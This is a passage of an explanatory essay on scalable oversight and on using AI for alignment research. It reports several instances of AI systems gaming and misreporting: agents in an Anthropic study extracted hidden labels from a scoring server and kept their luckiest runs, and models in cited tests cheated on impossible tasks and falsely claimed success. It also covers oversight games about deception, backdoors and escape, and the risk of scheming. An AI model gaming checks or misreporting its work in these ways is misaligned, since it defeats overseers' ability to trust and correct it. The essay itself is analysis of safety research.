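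The experiments also barely tested long debates. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds, and the self-play experiment found that judges did as well after one turn as after two. In theory, much of debate's power comes from following a disagreement through many rounds. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, far more than today's models manage in their couple of turns. A second round may matter when people debate. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose a lie.

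### One critique instead of a debate

Newer models have done better on problems that the judge can see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, another copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison was again a single consultant, but this one defended its own answer rather than an assigned one, so it was not forced to lie.

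Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and by 14.0 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a pair of Qwen3.5 models, the gain was 14.0 points under one set of instructions and 7.3 under a simpler one. Debate did not raise the score for two pairs of smaller or less capable models.

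In the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In training, approving a wrong answer is more dangerous than rejecting a right one.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised what it had been told. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairs of models. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

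Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. Asking a good critic once may be enough to check a finished answer. Elasky and colleagues did not train models on the resulting verdicts or test research proposals, so it is unclear whether the gain would last once a model had learned to satisfy the critic.

Earlier work at OpenAI also supports using critics. Elasky and colleagues cite studies by William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024, in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics also sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether critics can keep up with the answers they check depends on whether their skill improves faster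 than the answers become harder to criticise.

The critique studies partly test recursive reward modeling, because they show that an AI assistant can improve a person's evaluation. They don't test what happens over several rounds.

**Sandwiching**, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to measure how much these methods help people while experts can still check the result. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to try to match the experts without consulting them, and the researchers then compare their answers with the experts'. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. People can therefore get useful help from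 an assistant they can't fully trust. But the model in this experiment had no particular reason to mislead them, as a scheming model would.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another approach is to accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and test whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour anyway. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by much weaker ones. They hoped that the strong model could already do the task and would need only a rough indication of what the supervisor wanted.

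They measured success with the **performance gap recovered (PGR)**, the same score that Anthropic later used for its automated researchers:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

The best score comes from training the strong model on correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 90%. A student that learns from the weak supervisor's labels and scores 75% has recovered half of the gap:

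PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

At a PGR of 0.8 the student would score 84%, and the figure wouldn't show which questions it still got wrong.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and its supervisor when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for making confident predictions. No method worked in every setting, though. Results were particularly poor for reward modeling, where the model learns to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer. That was the task in the study closest to judging an AI's work.

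Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem could be harder than their experiments. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so they may learn to copy human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little experience of imitating GPT-2. Second, GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing that showed how to do these tasks well, but no such examples exist for work that no person can do.

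### Larger gaps between overseer and AI

The superalignment plan needs oversight to succeed at every step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the odds with four games. In each game an overseer tried to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. Models of many strengths, including GPT-4o, played both roles and earned a separate Elo rating for each. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

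p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind in the game wins about one time in 11. To see how skill in each game depends on general ability, Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. From the fitted curves they estimated how often oversight would work if the final AI were 400 Chatbot Arena points above the first overseer:

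| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps a group find a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. All four estimated success rates are therefore poor, and they fall further as the capability gap grows.

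These figures already assume that intermediate overseers are used wherever they would help. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five will work only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help in games that favour the overseer, while a single step is best when the opponent has the advantage.

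In debate, better judges picked the right side more often on most of the question sets, and stronger debaters did not get better at defeating them, which is a hopeful sign for the method. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code, but mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot. The numbers are rough guides at best, since the games are simple and the models were told to deceive. A model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

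### Use at the laboratories

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) says there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The paper mentions this in passing and doesn't describe a search for such cases. Laboratories may also use methods they haven't published.

This is compatible with Irving's account of models that supervise themselves, because a model can grade or criticise another model's work without a formal debate or a human judge. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. Staff then rely on an AI assistant's reading, as they would in recursive reward modeling, but the quotation doesn't indicate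 that anyone has tested whether the second copy catches the first one's mistakes.

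## Can alignment research itself be judged well enough?

Jan Leike argues for handing alignment research to AI on the grounds that evaluating such research is easier than producing it. A researcher might spend months looking for an experiment that settles a question, while a colleague might need only an afternoon to see that it does. If evaluation is that much easier, people can reward good work they could not have done themselves.

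This has some support in practice. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), the technical report on Anthropic's April study, that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the AI's methods than they would have spent inventing them. But they also had a score for every method, so they knew which ones were worth reading.

Similarly, it is very hard to tell whether a large program is secure, but once someone points to a specific hole, others can usually confirm it. If flaws in alignment research were as easy to confirm once pointed out, the research would be easy to supervise with AI critics. Obfuscated arguments are an exception because nobody can locate their flaws.

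### Delegating work one cannot judge

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main bottleneck is the people who delegate the research. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Such a client may hire a charlatan or reward an expert for hiding problems, and trial and error can't fix this because the client won't notice that anything has gone wrong.

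In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. Researchers look inside the model, see that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question, so its answer had nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. He thinks the best remedy is for the people in charge to learn more about aligning very capable AI, and that even partial expertise would help.

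A review posted with the essay replies that people generally find it easier to understand an idea than to come up with it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is fair, but a judge also has to reject wrong proposals, and people often find those convincing too.

Impressive AI results in other fields may not help much in judging AI's alignment research. A reply in the discussion of Wentworth's *The case against AI control research* (2025) predicts that AI will make real breakthroughs where checking is easy but produce plausible "slop" in alignment. Where checking is hard, training rewards work that appeals to evaluators' biases.

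Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that even experts can't tell which alignment proposals would work on a superintelligence, and that their feedback therefore can't train an AI to produce good ones. The chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses directing AI to solve alignment, according to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so a model trained on their ratings might just learn what its particular raters like.

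### Three kinds of alignment research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, thinks these worries apply much more to some alignment research than to the rest. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to check whether a number improved, such as how often a model lies on a benchmark. In ordinary empirical science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what else could explain the result, and later experiments can prove them wrong. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, because no test will give the answer before they have to decide.

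Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about measurable and empirical alignment research. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, and alignment researchers can run experiments on a model's behaviour and internals at computer speed. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries. His examples from alignment include the original proposals for debate and amplification. A safety case is also partly conceptual, because it has to combine many different results into one estimate of risk.

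He replies to the sceptics that researchers should automate empirical research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest of alignment research. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether an oversight method helps readers find the ones they had missed.

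Another option is to study how the AI generalizes. If people can check problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result gives some evidence of how it will do on level 3.

These experiments seem well worth running, but each needs a known answer. Somebody must still judge whether the results carry over to questions whose answers aren't known. Carlsmith himself doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowdworkers could evaluate new string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI debates.

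Mistakes may also do more harm in alignment research than in capabilities research. If bad evaluation ruins an attempt to make AI more capable, the developers can usually try again, but they may not get a second chance after relying on a bad safety case. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A developer can test a trading AI with pretend money, then with real money, and learn from the losses, but nobody can safely release a superintelligence to find out whether the research behind it was right. Alignment research could therefore progress more slowly than capabilities research even if alignment is solvable.

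### Two studies with measurable targets

In Anthropic's April study, Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 when training a model to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The two human researchers scored 0.23, but they had only tuned four existing methods, so their score isn't the best that people could do if they were free to try other approaches.

The agents' best method, which scored 0.97 in the original task, carried over to both mathematics and code, but a second method that Anthropic tested scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. Anthropic's summary says that the most effective method was tried on Claude Sonnet 4. According to Wen and colleagues, the method tried was a different one, which had scored 0.78 in the original task. It improved Sonnet 4's result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. How the best method would do in production is therefore still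 unknown.

The agents also gamed the score in ways other than choosing the most common answer. Anthropic had removed the correct labels from their workspaces, but a separate server scored each submission, so agents could work out the right labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on test questions from a different source or difficulty level, so testing on such questions, a common check for overfitting, would not have exposed them.

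The August study of ten alignment failures had a similar design and limits. The 28 human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures but couldn't revise them after seeing results. The AI's score for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts, which somewhat overstates how well the AI did. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two scores as directly comparable.

The study's safeguard against side effects was also weak. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the test could miss drops as large as about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, though each lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops could be partly noise. A version of the paper with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is clearer about what the study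 tested.

Both studies used **crisp tasks**, which have clear criteria for success. A **fuzzy task** needs judgement, and experts may disagree about the answer. The researchers had already done the fuzzy part by choosing what to measure. In the April study, for example, they had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion. PGR can't measure how closely this resembles people supervising a superintelligence.

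### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research don't intend harm. They focus on the **overall safety assessment**, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. They count a system as safe if it isn't **scheming**, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If an AI doing the research were scheming, it could also sabotage the work, which would make the assessment even less reliable.

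Nobody can safely give the next system a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and then judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on this fuzzy task is wrong in systematic ways. Science has often had this problem. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

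Training on reviewers' ratings favours the errors they miss. The AI may also make mistakes unlike any a person would make. For example, it might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer can easily fix this, but might never think to look for it.

Later, AI systems may also design the measures that other AI systems try to score well on in their research. A flaw in one measure would then affect every study that used it.

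Current models already make cruder errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. They would not know in advance whether an open research question could be answered.

Even if every paper is right about its own results, people can combine the papers badly. The papers may share an assumption or a method, or come from copies of the same model, so if one is misleading, the others may be misleading for the same reason.

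### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which might be wrong. The example includes no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much sharing a theory could matter.

Suppose the odds of scheming are even before anyone reads the papers. Each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If all ten are favourable and independent, the chance that the model is scheming is

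P(scheming) = 0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.002%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would look favourable whatever the model was like. The chance of ten favourable papers is then

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414 if the model is safe
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100 if it is scheming

P(scheming) = 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.414) ≈ 19%

The risk is more than 10,000 times higher than it first appeared, and nobody has misreported a single result.

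More papers of the same kind would not help. Twenty favourable papers would raise the chance of scheming to 32%, because even a safe model would probably produce a few unfavourable results in twenty tries, so a perfect record suggests that the assumption has failed. Testing the assumption itself would be far more useful. If tests lowered the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after ten favourable papers would be about 3%.

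Debate and recursive reward modeling don't yet have a good way to handle errors that several papers share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. An opponent in a debate could object to an assumption the papers share, but the judge would still have to decide whether it has a 10% or a 1% chance of being false. In recursive reward modeling, the user could ask a different assistant to review each paper. The user would still need to know how the papers' errors overlap, and assistants with similar training might all accept the same assumption.

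Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. This may help with links people know about, but not with those they have missed. Developers could also ask an AI to choose a few key papers, which would leave less evidence to combine, but they would then have to trust the AI's choice.

### Leike's case for optimism

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on these audits between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data also nearly eliminated one serious problem, harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

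He acknowledges that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His team also made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year.

Leike doesn't think the difficulty of judging alignment research has to prevent AI from doing it. Developers can already measure progress in several areas, and they could write detailed grading criteria for others. He expects researchers to be able to follow the work of a human-level AI alignment researcher because it is in their own field. If the AI has poor research taste, it can try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Even if people keep making the hardest decisions, they could do far more research once AI handles the engineering.

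Repeating an experiment is a good way to catch lucky results, but it wouldn't reveal a false assumption that every repetition shares. One reply to *Alignment is not solved* makes the related objection that human research groups make different mistakes and correct each other, while copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The reply also argues that reviewers can't check fuzzy judgement separately, because even routine coding involves many small decisions about what to plot or which pattern to report.

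Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. He also thinks most of the small decisions don't matter much. He may be right, but reviewers would need to know which ones do matter. In the August study, the agents already produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required a short paper explaining each method before its results came in.

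Other researchers share some of Leike's optimism about current models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most of these models are pretty well aligned. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected.

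But both think that overseeing systems much smarter than people is a different problem, and Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing at that point. Leike hopes that human-level AI researchers will solve this problem before such systems exist. He also warns that they may not have much time, because automating research could make AI capabilities improve much faster.
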